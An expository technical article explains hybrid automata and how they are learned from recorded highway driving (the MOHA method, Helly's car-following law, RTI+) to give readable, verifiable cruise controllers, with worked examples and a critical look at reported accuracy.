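# Hybrid automata as readable and verifiable models of learned driving behaviour

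## Hybrid automata and the car-following task

A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model of a system that changes both continuously, as a car's speed does, and by sudden switches, as when a cruise controller stops holding a speed and starts to brake. It is a finite state machine (a diagram of a few nodes with arrows between them) in which each node, or mode, has its own differential equation. Computer scientists developed the model in the 1990s to prove properties of physical processes under digital control. More recently, researchers have fitted hybrid automata to recordings of people driving, hoping to get a controller that a person can read and a program can check.

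Controllers learned from data usually cannot be read or verified. Conventional control theory requires the engineer to understand the machine and its surroundings before writing the control law. In his 2019 doctoral thesis, *Intelligent control systems*, Lin considers this infeasible for driving in uncertain traffic. The alternative is imitation learning, in which a program adjusts a controller until its output in each recorded situation is close to what the driver did. A good fit is evidence that the controller behaves like a driver in situations similar to the recorded ones, but it is not evidence about other situations. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few emergencies, so developers commonly run the controller in simulation as well. Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019), in *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, object that simulated tests are not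 enough because unexpected situations will eventually occur in practice.

The learned controller is often a neural network. In a feed-forward network, the simplest kind, the inputs pass through a series of layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned weights, adds them up and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Signals only move forward, and the network keeps no memory of earlier inputs. It can have millions of weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a driver would recognise. A hybrid automaton learned from the same driving might have a handful of modes, each with a four-parameter equation. Whether this smaller model can actually be understood, or proved safe, depends on its details.

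### The parts of a hybrid automaton

Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, a paper whose first version appeared in 1996, gives a definition that later work on driving has kept with small changes of notation. A hybrid automaton has these parts:

- A finite set of real-valued variables $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$, such as positions and speeds. Their number $n$ is the dimension of the automaton.
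- A finite set of modes, which many papers call locations, and a finite set of switches, the arrows that lead from one mode to another. Each switch has a label from a finite set of events.
- For each mode, an initial condition: the values that the variables may have if the system starts there.
- For each mode, a flow: a condition on the variables and their rates of change $\dot{x}_1, \dots, \dot{x}_n$, usually a differential equation.
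- For each mode, an invariant: a condition that the variables must satisfy for as long as the system remains in the mode.
- For each switch, a guard, which is the condition under which the switch may happen, and a reset, which fixes the values of the variables just after it.

Henzinger combines the guard and the reset into one "jump condition" that relates the values before a switch to the values after it. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, which makes an automaton easier to read. Resets often change nothing, since a car's position and speed do not jump when its controller changes mode. They are useful mainly for clocks, where a switch can set a timer to zero so that a later guard can refer to the time elapsed.

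A guard allows a hybrid automaton to switch modes, while an invariant forces it to leave a mode before the invariant is violated. In Henzinger's thermostat, the temperature $x$ falls from 20 degrees according to $\dot{x} = -0.1x$ while the heater is off. The guard for turning the heater on is $x < 19$ and the invariant of the "off" mode is $x \geq 18$, so the heater may come on once the temperature drops below 19 and must come on by the time it reaches 18. Solving the equation shows that the switch can occur at any time between about 0.51 and 1.05 units of time after the start.

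### One run of a two-mode cruise controller

A small cruise controller shows how the parts work together. Its three variables are the gap $g$ in metres, the speed $v$ of the follower (the car under control) and the speed $u$ of the leader (the car in front), with both speeds in metres per second. In both modes the gap changes at the rate $\dot{g} = u - v$. We assume for now that the leader holds its speed, so $\dot{u} = 0$. The modes differ as follows.

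| | Cruise | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of the follower's speed | $\dot{v} = 0$ | $\dot{v} = -2$ |
| Invariant | $g \geq 5(v - u)$ | $v \geq u$ |
| Guard for switching to the other mode | $g \leq 6(v - u)$ | $v \leq u$ |

If the follower is faster and neither car changes speed, the cars will touch in $g/(v-u)$ seconds. Braking may therefore begin once six seconds remain and must begin when five remain. It ends when the two speeds are equal. Neither switch resets a variable.

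Suppose the system starts in Cruise with a gap of 100 m, the follower at 30 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s. The gap shrinks by 10 m every second. After 4 seconds it is 60 m, which is six times the speed difference, so the guard for switching to Brake holds. If the system switches at once, then after $s$ seconds in Brake the follower's speed is $30 - 2s$ and the gap is $60 - 10s + s^2$. At $s = 5$ the follower has slowed to 20 m/s and the gap is 35 m. The guard back to Cruise now holds, and the invariant of Brake would fail if the system braked any longer, so the system switches. From then on both cars travel at 20 m/s, 35 m apart.

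Sarwar and colleagues define a run of a hybrid automaton as an alternation of timed transitions, in which the variables follow the flow of one mode for some duration, and discrete transitions, in which the mode changes and no time passes. The first point of a run must satisfy an initial condition, and the variables must satisfy the guard at each switch. Within a mode, the variables must satisfy the invariant at every instant, not only when a computer samples them.

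Sarwar and colleagues use a cruise-control automaton to supervise a possibly faulty controller that issues one command per second. Their follower starts 95 m behind a leader at 50 km/h, and the automaton allows acceleration only while the gap exceeds 100 m. The gap opens past 100 m, the car accelerates, and the gap falls below 100 m again at 5.22 seconds, between two commands. A check at whole seconds would have detected this only at 6 seconds. The supervisor uses the flow to find the crossing time and inserts a command to stop accelerating at 5.22 seconds.

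The definition allows an automaton to switch infinitely often within a finite time, which no physical controller could do. Henzinger calls an automaton nonzeno if time can always advance without limit, and remarks that only nonzeno designs can be built.

### A leader who may do anything within limits

The automaton allows many runs besides the one above. If the follower had waited until the last permitted moment to brake, it would have started after 5 seconds, at a gap of 50 m, and ended 25 m behind the leader. Any final gap between 25 and 35 m is possible. Because it allows more than one run, the automaton is nondeterministic. Lin and Antsaklis (2014), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, call an ordinary finite automaton deterministic if it has at most one run on a given input and nondeterministic if it can have several. In a hybrid automaton, runs can differ in when a switch happens, in their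 starting values, or in their rates of change if a flow allows a range of rates.

A range of rates lets an engineer model something whose behaviour nobody controls. In another of Henzinger's examples, a train passes a sensor 1,000 m before a level crossing and then approaches at a speed that can vary freely between 30 and 50 m/s. The crossing gate takes 10 seconds to close. The fastest train comes within 10 m of the crossing after 19.8 seconds, so a controller that reacts within 9.8 seconds closes the gate in time for every train the model allows. The calculation doesn't require a forecast of how trains usually drive, and the model, being nondeterministic, assigns no probabilities to the possible speeds.

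Lin, Verwer and Dolan model the leader in car following in the same way, giving it no controller and allowing it any trajectory within set ranges of speed and acceleration. In the two-mode example this means replacing $\dot{u} = 0$ with $-4 \leq \dot{u} \leq 0$, where 4 m/s² is the hardest braking their model permits, and adding that the leader does not reverse. The new model still includes the constant-speed leader from the first run, and the follower still ends up 35 m behind it. But it also includes a leader that brakes at 4 m/s² from the moment the follower starts braking at 2 m/s². The gap after $s$ seconds is then $60 - 10s - s^2$ metres, which reaches zero at 4.2 seconds. The controller is the same in both cases, so a test drive behind a steady leader would not have revealed the collision.

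If a controller avoids collision with every leader in such a model, it avoids collision with every real leader that respects the limits. This guarantee does not cover a leader that runs into a stationary lorry, because such a car loses speed much faster than 4 m/s². The model also includes leaders that brake as hard as they can for no reason, so a controller that is safe behind all of them may have to keep a larger distance than most people do.

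### Car following and Helly's law

Car following is the task of driving behind another car in the same lane by controlling speed alone, without considering anything else on the road. In *MOHA*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) learned a multi-mode hybrid automaton (MOHA) for this task from recordings of US highway traffic. Its inputs are the follower's speed, the gap and the relative speed of the two cars, and its output is the follower's acceleration.

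Traffic researchers had been writing equations for car following long before anyone learned one from data. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) describes the traditional models as transparent equations that compute the follower's speed or acceleration from its position and speed relative to the leader, and points out that engineers could in principle use them to control automated vehicles. Inside each mode of MOHA stands one of these equations, a law that Walter Helly published in 1959:

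$$a = C_1\,\Delta v + C_2\,(\Delta x - D), \qquad D = \alpha + \beta v$$

Here $a$ is the follower's acceleration, $\Delta v$ is the leader's speed minus the follower's, $\Delta x$ is the gap and $v$ is the follower's speed. The first term makes the follower speed up when the leader is pulling away ($\Delta v > 0$) and slow down when the follower is closing in. The second term makes the follower accelerate when the gap is larger than $D$, the gap the driver wants, and decelerate when it is smaller. *Parameter Identification on Helly's Car-Following Model* (Ambrosio-Lázaro, Quezada-Téllez and Rosas-Jaimes, 2018) interprets $C_1$ and $C_2$ as sensitivities, which are low for a driver who reacts little to the car in front and high for one who reacts strongly.

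The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine the desired gap $D$. The driver wants the distance $\alpha$ at any speed, and $\beta$ is the extra time gap, in seconds, that the driver wants to add to it. If both cars travel at the same speed and the gap equals $D$, both terms are zero, so the speeds and the gap stay constant. *Measuring Impact of Adaptive and Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Throughput* (2016) uses default values of $\alpha = 4$ m and $\beta = 2.05$ s in its equilibrium formula for Helly's model, giving a gap of 45 m at 20 m/s.

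Lin, Verwer and Dolan report quite different values for a single mode fitted to human driving: $C_1 = 0.0425$, $C_2 = 0.0051$, $\alpha = 22.37$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Because $\beta$ is so small, the desired gap hardly depends on speed, rising only from 24.4 m at 20 m/s to 25.4 m at 30 m/s. The time headway, which is the gap divided by the speed, therefore falls from 1.2 to 0.85 seconds, well under the two seconds that the same paper mentions as advice for highway driving. A reader can work this out from the parameters with simple arithmetic, and it already gives some reason for concern about how the law behaves at high speed.

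The two terms can also cancel. For a follower at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a leader at 18 m/s, the fitted values give −0.085 m/s² for the first term and +0.080 m/s² for the second, so the follower barely slows. It is closing in on the leader, but the gap is also about 16 m larger than its desired gap.

The textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* lists conditions that a reasonable car-following law should meet. Acceleration should fall as the follower's own speed rises and should not fall as the gap grows. Helly's law meets both conditions when its parameters are positive. On an empty road, acceleration should also drop to zero at the driver's preferred speed. Helly's law does not meet this condition, because it contains no preferred speed and its second term grows without bound as the gap does. Anyone who uses it as a controller has to impose a top speed separately,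 as Lin, Verwer and Dolan do.

Its great convenience is its form. Substituting $D$ gives

$$a = C_1\,\Delta v + C_2\,\Delta x - C_2\beta v - C_2\alpha,$$

in which every term is a constant multiple of a variable except the last, which is a constant. Such an equation is affine, and affine flows are what the checking program used for MOHA can handle. Helly's original law also included a delay for the driver's reaction time. Lin, Verwer and Dolan dropped it because the program cannot keep track of past values.

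One set of four parameters is unlikely to describe a driver all the time. Ambrosio-Lázaro and colleagues fitted Helly's law to two trials with the same car on the same loop of congested streets in Mexico City, and obtained a $C_1$ of 0.645 from one and 0.092 from the other, while $C_2$ stayed close to 0.2 in both. Their measurements were rough (a phone app estimated the distances, and they interpolated the missing values), so some of the sevenfold difference may be noise. They concluded that the parameters are not entirely constant. Lin, Zhang and colleagues also note that individual drivers change their behaviour over time, and argue that a single law fitted to all the data misses these changes. A hybrid automaton can have several modes, each with its own values for the four parameters, and can represent when a driver switches between them.

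### What "safe" means

The safety property for car following is that the gap $\Delta x$ stays above zero at every instant of every run, for every permitted starting point and every permitted behaviour of the leader. Some researchers add a margin; Sarwar and colleagues require the gap to stay above 10 m. Uneventful drives can't prove the property, however many there are, because a single run that ends in a collision refutes it. To prove it, a program has to compute a set that contains every situation a run can reach and show that the set includes no collisions.

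The property covers very little of what people want from a car. A follower that stays parked satisfies it, as long as the leader does not reverse. Lin, Verwer and Dolan therefore measure separately how closely a controller's driving resembles a human driver's, and a controller can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the first MOHA paper, Lin, Zhang and colleagues measured the fit to human driving and acknowledged that safety remained an open question. They wrote that a controller designed from data has no theoretical guarantee because it might have learned from poor drivers, although averaging over thousands of people reduces this concern.

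### Describing driving before learning it

Lin and Antsaklis trace research on hybrid systems to work in the 1960s on machines with relays, and date serious interest to the early 1990s, when digital controllers had spread into all kinds of physical equipment. Control engineers added jumps to their differential equations, while computer scientists put differential equations inside state machines. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues took the second approach when they introduced the hybrid automaton in papers of 1993 and 1995. Their main interest was verification, which means proving that a given model has a given property.

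Hybrid automata suit driving because a driver seems to do one thing at a time and to do it continuously. *Modelling driving behaviour using hybrid automata* (Schwarze, Buntins and colleagues, 2013) divides joining a motorway into three modes: approaching the acceleration lane, filtering in, and driving on after the merge. The car's position determines when the model switches modes. Filtering in can begin once the car is past 25 m and must begin by 26 m, and it ends between 70 and 80 m.

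The flows are less usual. Schwarze and colleagues, who come largely from behavioural psychology, left acceleration and steering during the merge as unknown functions and had the computer choose them to maximise a score called the "reinforcement value". The score falls when the driver is subjected to strong forces or the car is close to another; after the merge, it also falls when the car deviates from the desired speed. In simulation, the manoeuvre depended on the other car's speed. When that car was travelling at 79 km/h, the merging car stayed slow and filtered in behind it, but at 78 km/h the merging car accelerated and went in ahead. A smooth score had therefore produced an abrupt change of behaviour between two nearly identical situations, which is useful to know about a controller before it is on the road.

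Schwarze and colleagues judged these results by whether the simulated trajectories looked plausible. They had tuned the parameters until a car on an empty motorway merged smoothly, and chosen the three modes and the boundaries between them by hand, from assumptions about what drivers want. A program that learns a hybrid automaton from recorded driving has to find the modes, boundaries and parameters in the data.

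## Learning a hybrid automaton from recorded driving

A recording of someone driving contains speeds, gaps and accelerations, but it does not mark where one mode ends and another begins. A program that has to find the modes therefore faces a circular problem. It has to sort the samples by mode before it can fit a differential equation to each one, but it needs those equations to sort the samples. The guards depend on both, since they lie where the driving passes from one equation to another. The program cannot feasibly try every possibility, because even 275 samples, less than half a minute of driving at ten samples per second, can be divided among six modes in $6^{275}$, or about $10^{214}$, ways. Teng, Liu and Sreenath (2026), in *Learning Continuous Neural Representation of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, call the problem inherently combinatorial because a program has to identify modes, guards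 and continuous dynamics jointly.

Lin and colleagues avoid this circularity by working in a fixed order. They reduce the recordings to strings of symbols, learn a timed automaton (a state machine whose transitions also depend on elapsed time) from the strings, group its states into modes, and then fit a car-following law to each mode. Each step is tractable, but a poor early choice stays in the model because no later step revises it.

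The method has two forerunners. In 2011 Verwer, de Weerdt and Witteveen used timed automata to recognise truck drivers' behaviour, such as whether they accelerated normally or too fast. According to Lin, they learned from labelled sequences and built separate classifiers for the speed and fuel sensors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2017) learned a model of car following from unlabelled data in *Car-following Behavior Model Learning Using Timed Automata*. Their model, an early version of MOHA, could analyse recordings but could not drive.

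### Three signals and ten symbols

The recordings come from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a programme of the US Federal Highway Administration. Seven cameras filmed a 503-metre, six-lane stretch of Interstate 80, and software extracted each vehicle's position ten times per second. Lin uses three 15-minute recordings from this site, made in the late afternoon as congestion built up, and three from US Highway 101, made in the morning. For every pair of consecutive cars in a lane, he extracts MOHA's three inputs and the acceleration it must predict.

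Algorithms for learning state machines work on letters, so Lin first has to convert the three input signals into an alphabet. He uses k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. More centres always fit the data more closely. Lin looks for the number beyond which an extra centre brings little improvement, finds that anything from 9 to 12 would be reasonable for the first I-80 recording, and picks 10. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same recording, list these centres:

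| Event symbol | Follower's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Relative speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 13.69 | 57.87 | 0.79 |
| b | 10.54 | 36.13 | 3.02 |
| c | 7.74 | 15.63 | −2.88 |
| d | 5.94 | 15.55 | 4.82 |
| e | 19.41 | 204.18 | −3.12 |
| f | 17.25 | 96.09 | −0.98 |
| g | 12.99 | 39.74 | −9.67 |
| h | 8.38 | 24.00 | 2.52 |
| i | 10.10 | 24.47 | −7.02 |
| j | 4.12 | 10.13 | 0.12 |

Each symbol represents all situations that are closer to its centre than to any other symbol's centre. For example, a follower might be driving at 7 m/s, 14 m behind a leader that is 1 m/s slower. In the units of the table, this situation's squared distance is 6.7 from the centre of c and 24.5 from the next nearest centre, j, so its symbol is c.

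Comparing two distances in this way is a linear condition. For a situation $x$ and two centres $p$ and $q$, $\lVert x-p\rVert^2 \le \lVert x-q\rVert^2$ simplifies to $2(q-p)\cdot x \le \lVert q\rVert^2-\lVert p\rVert^2$ because the $\lVert x\rVert^2$ terms cancel. Each region therefore has flat faces, and guards of that shape suit the programs that check hybrid automata.

Eight of the ten centres lie below 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. The model has learned mostly from dense, slow traffic, so it may be poorly suited to cruise control on an open motorway.

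### Timed strings

A follower often stays in one region for several seconds, so a string with one letter per sample would consist largely of repeats. Lin records only the changes, together with the time between them. In his illustration, which uses speed alone and three symbols, 275 samples become five pairs:

$$(c,0)\,(b,46)\,(a,17)\,(b,124)\,(c,29)$$

The value beside a symbol is the number of samples since the previous symbol began. The car was therefore in region c for 46 samples, then in b for 17, a for 124, b for 29 and c for the remaining 59. The string omits the last duration because no further change followed.

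Durations matter because gentle and hard braking can produce the same sequence of regions and differ only in timing. The timed string does not record how the signals move within a region.

### Merging and splitting with RTI+

Lin learns the timed automaton with RTI+ ("real-time identification from positive data"), an algorithm from Verwer's 2010 doctoral thesis. "Positive" means that the data contain only examples of what drivers did, with no examples of what they would never do. Each state of the resulting automaton has one probability distribution over the next symbol and another over the delay before it. Each transition has a symbol and a time guard, an interval that must contain the delay. The automaton is deterministic, so from any state, a given symbol after a given delay leads to only one next state.

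Finding the smallest automaton that agrees with a set of examples is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. RTI+ therefore proceeds greedily. It begins by storing all the strings in a tree. Lin illustrates this with six short ones:

$$(a,1);\quad (a,1)(b,2)(b,1);\quad (a,1)(b,1)(a,1);\quad (b,2);\quad (b,2)(b,1);\quad (b,1)(b,1)$$

Strings that start with the same symbols share a path from the root, whatever their delays, so the tree has only seven states. All its time guards are initially set to [1, 2], the full range of delays in the data. At this stage the tree reproduces only the sequences in the examples.

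RTI+ then changes the tree by splitting transitions and merging states. A split divides a transition in two according to delay. In the example, when *b* follows *a*, the next symbol is *a* if the delay was 1 and *b* if it was 2. Splitting the guard into [1, 1] and [2, 2] would give these two cases separate states. A merge combines two states into one. To keep the automaton deterministic, it also combines the states that follow them on the same symbol. Merging a state with one of its ancestors creates a loop, which lets the automaton handle journeys longer than any it learned from.

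A likelihood-ratio test decides which operations to carry out. It compares a simpler model, with two states merged or a transition left whole, to a richer one that keeps them separate. If $L$ is the probability that a model gives to the data, the test computes

$$y = -2\ln\frac{L(\text{simpler})}{L(\text{richer})}.$$

If the simpler model is right and there is plenty of data, $y$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter in the richer model. This distribution gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance.

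Suppose that 40 strings pass through each of two states and that only h or j can come next. If h follows 30 times in one state and 10 times in the other, $y$ is 20.9 and the p-value is about 0.000005, so the states are too different to merge. If the counts are 22 and 18, $y$ is 0.8 and the p-value is 0.37, which allows a merge. For each transition, RTI+ considers all splits and all merges of the transition's target with states it has already made permanent. It makes the split with the lowest p-value if that is below 0.05. Otherwise it makes the merge with the highest p-value if that is above 0.05. If neither applies, the target becomes a new permanent state.

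This procedure merges two states unless the data show a difference between them, and a state that few drivers passed through rarely has enough data to show one. Unusual sequences, such as those in emergency braking, will therefore tend to end up in the same states as ordinary driving.

RTI+ found 34 states in the full first I-80 recording. One of its splits separates drivers by how long they spent in region h before entering region i. Those who took up to 37 samples (3.7 seconds) move to one state, and those who took longer move to another.

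### From states to modes

Thirty-four states are too many for a set of modes, because some would have too few samples to fit a law reliably. Lin groups them with the help of the recordings. He feeds the training strings through the finished automaton, notes the sequence of states that each one visits, and looks for short sequences that many drivers have in common. He explains the procedure on an invented automaton with five states, whose delays are in seconds:

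| From | Event | Delay | Probability | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | slow down | any | 0.2 | $q_1$ |
| $q_0$ | constant speed | any | 0.8 | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | slow down | 30 to 60 | 0.1 | $q_1$ |
| $q_2$ | speed up | 0 to 10 | 0.9 | $q_3$ |
| $q_3$ | constant speed | any | 1.0 | $q_4$ |
| $q_4$ | slow down | any | 1.0 | $q_2$ |

The follower starts in $q_0$, far behind a leader that is speeding up. If it slows down, it falls too far back to be following anyone and ends in $q_1$. If it keeps its speed and then accelerates within ten seconds, it catches up and enters the loop $q_2, q_3, q_4$, which represents normal car following. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, so $q_0, q_2, q_3, q_4$ has probability $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 1.0 = 0.72$.

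Five recorded strings pass through this automaton. Two of them visit $q_0, q_1$. The other three visit $q_0, q_2, q_1$, then $q_0, q_2, q_3, q_4$, and finally $q_0, q_2, q_3, q_4, q_2, q_3, q_4$. Lin keeps the sequences that occur in at least two strings and lists six: $q_0q_1$, $q_0q_2$, $q_2q_3$, $q_3q_4$, $q_2q_3q_4$ and $q_0q_2q_3$. The sequence $q_2q_1$ drops out because it occurs only once. (By the same rule $q_0q_2q_3q_4$ belongs on the list too, but Lin leaves it out.)

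To compare two sequences of lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$, he uses the Jaro score, a measure of similarity that other researchers have used to match names in databases:

$$J = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{m}{L_1}+\frac{m}{L_2}+\frac{m-t}{m}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of matching states and $t$ is half the number of matches that appear in a different order. Two states match if they are identical and their positions differ by at most $\lfloor \max(L_1,L_2)/2 \rfloor - 1$. If nothing matches, the score is zero. The sequences 1, 6, 2 and 1, 6, 2, 1 have three matches in the same order, so their score is $(1 + 0.75 + 1)/3 = 0.917$ and their distance, one minus the score, is 0.083. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly joins the two closest groups of sequences and stops at a distance the user chooses.

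For the toy example, Lin supposes as an illustration that this leaves two clusters, one with only $q_0q_1$ and the other with the remaining five sequences, but his formula does not produce them. For sequences of two or three states the permitted difference in position is zero, so $q_3q_4$ has no match with any other sequence on the list, not even with $q_2q_3q_4$, which contains it. This is a weakness of the measure, which can treat two short pieces of the same manoeuvre as entirely unlike each other if one starts a step later.

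The last step assigns each state to a mode by majority vote among the clusters in which it appears. With Lin's two clusters, $q_1$ goes into one mode and $q_2$, $q_3$ and $q_4$ go into another, while the initial state needs no mode. If $q_0q_2$ had been in the first cluster, $q_2$ would still belong to the second mode by three sequences to one. This vote is the improvement that made MOHA usable as a controller. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, three states belonged to two clusters each, so it was unclear which law a controller should apply in those states.

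Lin uses an automaton instead of clustering the symbols directly because, he argues, symbols are ambiguous. In the toy example, "constant speed, slow down" may come from a driver who is dropping out of car following ($q_0, q_2, q_1$) or from one who is adjusting speed behind the leader ($q_3, q_4, q_2$). The automaton's states depend on what happened before, so they distinguish the two cases.

The procedure yields six modes from the first I-80 recording, three of which Lin interprets as steady following at short, medium and long distance. The number of modes depends on the data and on settings the user must choose: how long a shared sequence must be, how many drivers must share it, and where the clustering stops.

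### Fitting the laws and choosing a mode on the road

Every sample in the recordings now belongs to a mode, since each has a symbol, each symbol led to a state and each state has a mode. Lin fits a separate car-following law to the samples of each mode. One candidate is Helly's law in its fuller form, with a reaction delay and a desired gap that also depends on the follower's acceleration. The other is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a nonlinear law:

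$$a = a_0\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{\Delta x}\right)^2\right]$$

It includes a preferred speed $v_0$, which Helly's law lacks, and a desired minimum gap $s^*$ that depends on the follower's speed and the relative speed.

Zhang and colleagues fit the parameters with differential evolution, a search method that needs no derivatives. It keeps a population of 15 candidate parameter sets. To make a new candidate, the algorithm adds half the difference between two sets to a third, then mixes the result with an existing set. The new candidate replaces that existing set if it predicts the recorded accelerations better. The search runs for up to 500 generations.

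The procedure doesn't use acceleration until this point. The symbols depend on the situation, the states on the order and timing of the symbols, and the modes on which states tend to occur together. MOHA's modes therefore group situations with similar histories, and drivers don't necessarily respond the same way throughout a mode. If they don't, the fitted law averages over different responses.

When MOHA drives, it goes through these steps at each sample:

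1. It finds the centre nearest to the current speed, gap and relative speed, which gives the symbol.
2. If the symbol is the same as before, the automaton stays in its state. If it is new, the automaton takes the transition whose symbol matches and whose time guard contains the delay since the last change.
3. It looks up the mode of the current state and applies that mode's law to the current speed, gap and relative speed to get an acceleration.

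Many transitions have no effect on how the car drives, because the law changes only if the new state belongs to a different mode. Two cars in the same situation can be in different modes if they reached that situation differently.

### How well the model fits

Lin trained the models on 80 percent of each data set and tested them on the rest. In this one-step test, the model predicts the acceleration from each recorded situation, and its prediction does not affect the next situation. Errors therefore cannot build up as they can when a model drives a whole journey by itself. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) in m/s² with Helly's law.

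| Model | I80-1 | I80-2 | I80-3 | US101-1 | US101-2 | US101-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One law for all data | 0.998 | 1.464 | 1.642 | 1.643 | 1.541 | 1.345 |
| Higgs and Abbas | 1.100 | 1.421 | 1.622 | 1.627 | 1.475 | 1.322 |
| Symbol clustering | 0.932 | 1.377 | 1.565 | 1.601 | 1.366 | 1.301 |
| MOHA | 0.923 | 1.366 | 1.555 | 1.596 | 1.345 | 1.298 |
| One law per state | 0.912 | 1.365 | 1.554 | 1.590 | 1.341 | 1.296 |

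MOHA's error is 3 to 13 percent lower than that of a single law. MOHA also beats Higgs and Abbas's 2015 method, which cuts each recording into segments and clusters them by their average values, ignoring the order of the segments.

Symbol clustering, which groups similar strings of symbols without timing or states, achieves 88 to 94 percent of MOHA's improvement on every recording, so most of the gain does not come from the automaton. MOHA lowers the error by at most another 1.5 percent. Lin replies that symbol clustering can only sort existing data and cannot drive a car, because it has no mechanism for moving from one cluster to the next. This is a fair defence of the automaton as a controller, but not as a way of fitting data better. Lin did not test a simpler controller with one law for each of the ten symbols, which would need no memory.

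Giving every state its own law lowers the error slightly further but requires 34 laws instead of six. When the IDM replaces Helly's law, the model with one law per state does worse than MOHA on five of the six recordings. Lin warns of overfitting when a law has too few samples, and the IDM results are consistent with that.

MOHA with the IDM has a lower error than MOHA with Helly's law on four recordings, by at most 3 percent, and a higher error on the other two. Helly's law is affine, which makes it far easier to verify, and choosing it sacrifices little accuracy on this test.

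Zhang and colleagues had reported a much larger improvement on the first I-80 recording. With Helly's law, their average error fell from 0.4836 for a single law to 0.0122 for the clustered model, a factor of about 40. They do not say which error they measured, so their figures cannot be compared with Lin's. Lin's root-mean-square errors for the same recording differ by under 8 percent and are safer to rely on.

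On an ordinary processor, learning the structure (assigning the symbols, running RTI+ and clustering the states) took under two minutes. Fitting the laws took 34 minutes.

### Noise in the recordings

An error of 0.9 m/s² or more is large for ordinary traffic, but some of it may come from the recorded data. The cameras recorded positions, and calculating acceleration from positions magnifies small measurement errors. At ten samples per second, a one-centimetre error in one position changes the acceleration calculated from it and its two neighbours by 2 m/s². Smoothing reduces such errors but can also remove real braking from the data.

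Neither Lin nor Zhang and colleagues estimate how much noise remains in the accelerations they use. Zhang and colleagues cite a version of the first I-80 recording that the traffic researchers Montanino and Punzo reconstructed. Lin's centres for this recording are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so he probably used the same version. If the other five recordings were not reconstructed in the same way, that could partly explain why every model has a larger error on them, but so could differences in traffic.

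This kind of noise affects all the models on a recording equally, so the differences between them look smaller than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that independent noise contributed 0.8 m/s² to the errors on the first I-80 recording. Removing it would leave 0.60 m/s² for the single law and 0.46 m/s² for MOHA, so MOHA's improvement would be 23 percent instead of 8. Nobody can tell which percentage is closer to the true improvement without measuring the noise.

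### Other ways to learn a hybrid automaton

Some methods take the steps in a different order. Yang, Beg and colleagues start with the flows in *A Framework for Identification and Validation of Affine Hybrid Automata*. Their program cuts each recording wherever a signal changes abruptly. For each segment, it describes the set of all affine equations that reproduce the segment to within a chosen error. If the sets for two segments overlap, one equation can account for both, so the program assigns them to the same mode.

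The program then finds the guards. The points at which the system switched from one equation to another should lie near a boundary, so the program repeatedly draws a random plane through the points and keeps the one with the most points close to it. It then removes those points and searches for another plane. Finally, it arranges the sequences of modes in a prefix tree and merges modes that have the same equation and compatible transitions.

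The result is a full hybrid automaton, in which each mode is defined by how the system responds. Yang and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated systems whose true automaton they knew, including a heating system and a voltage converter. They added noise to the converter's signals and still obtained an accurate model. Learning took about a minute for the converter and three hours for an object moving across a grid. Human drivers are harder to model because no exact equation governs their behaviour within a mode. Hardly any two segments of human driving would share an equation under a strict error limit, while nearly all of them might under a loose one. Yang and colleagues describe inferring hybrid automata as an open problem.

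Lin explored a compromise elsewhere in his thesis. He learned regression automata by merging states based on both symbols and numerical values, so that the quantity to be predicted influences the automaton's structure. He used them to forecast wind speed, not to model driving.

The system's response can also guide the choice of alphabet. Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning*, object to clustering because it groups values that are numerically close, whether or not the system treats them alike. They use decision trees to find the ranges that best predict the system's state. For a detector of network attacks, the trees divided the number of traffic flows at 454 and 3,500. On average over two systems, the learned ranges gave state machines with about half as many states and transitions as ranges chosen by experts,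 and 42 percent higher accuracy. Ayoughi and colleagues did not compare their trees with k-means, and their state machines contain no differential equations. Their method also needs to observe the system's state during training, which the attack detector reports. Drivers do not report theirs, so for car following the trees would have to predict something measurable, such as acceleration.

Neural methods can avoid the search for modes. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CHyLL* that earlier neural models with explicit switching conditions fail to learn if they never trigger a switch during training. Their own method is for systems whose variables jump, such as a ball that reverses its velocity when it bounces. They treat the states just before and after the jump as the same point, which makes the motion continuous, and train a network to represent it in a space with more dimensions.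 The 2026 paper by Teng, Liu and Sreenath extends this to jumps with random outcomes. Neither method has to divide the recordings into segments, a step that is sensitive to noise. Car following would benefit less, because positions and speeds do not jump when a driver changes mode. The trained network also has no separate modes or guards for an engineer to inspect.

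## What it means for an automaton to represent a controller

When a car's controller is a trained network, an engineer can fit a hybrid automaton to it and check the automaton instead. How useful this check is depends on how the automaton is related to the controller.

An automaton can be the controller itself, as in MOHA, where it computes the acceleration and the car needs no other controller. It can also be an approximate copy, fitted to another controller's behaviour so that the two usually give similar commands. Or it can be a sound abstraction, a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the original and usually some extra ones. The table shows what a safety check of the automaton establishes about the controller that drives the car.

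| The automaton is | A proof that it is safe means | A collision in one of its runs means |
|---|---|---|
| the controller itself | the controller is safe | the controller is unsafe |
| an approximate copy | nothing certain | nothing certain |
| a sound abstraction | the controller is safe | nothing certain |

As before, any such proof holds only as far as the real traffic and the car itself respect the model.

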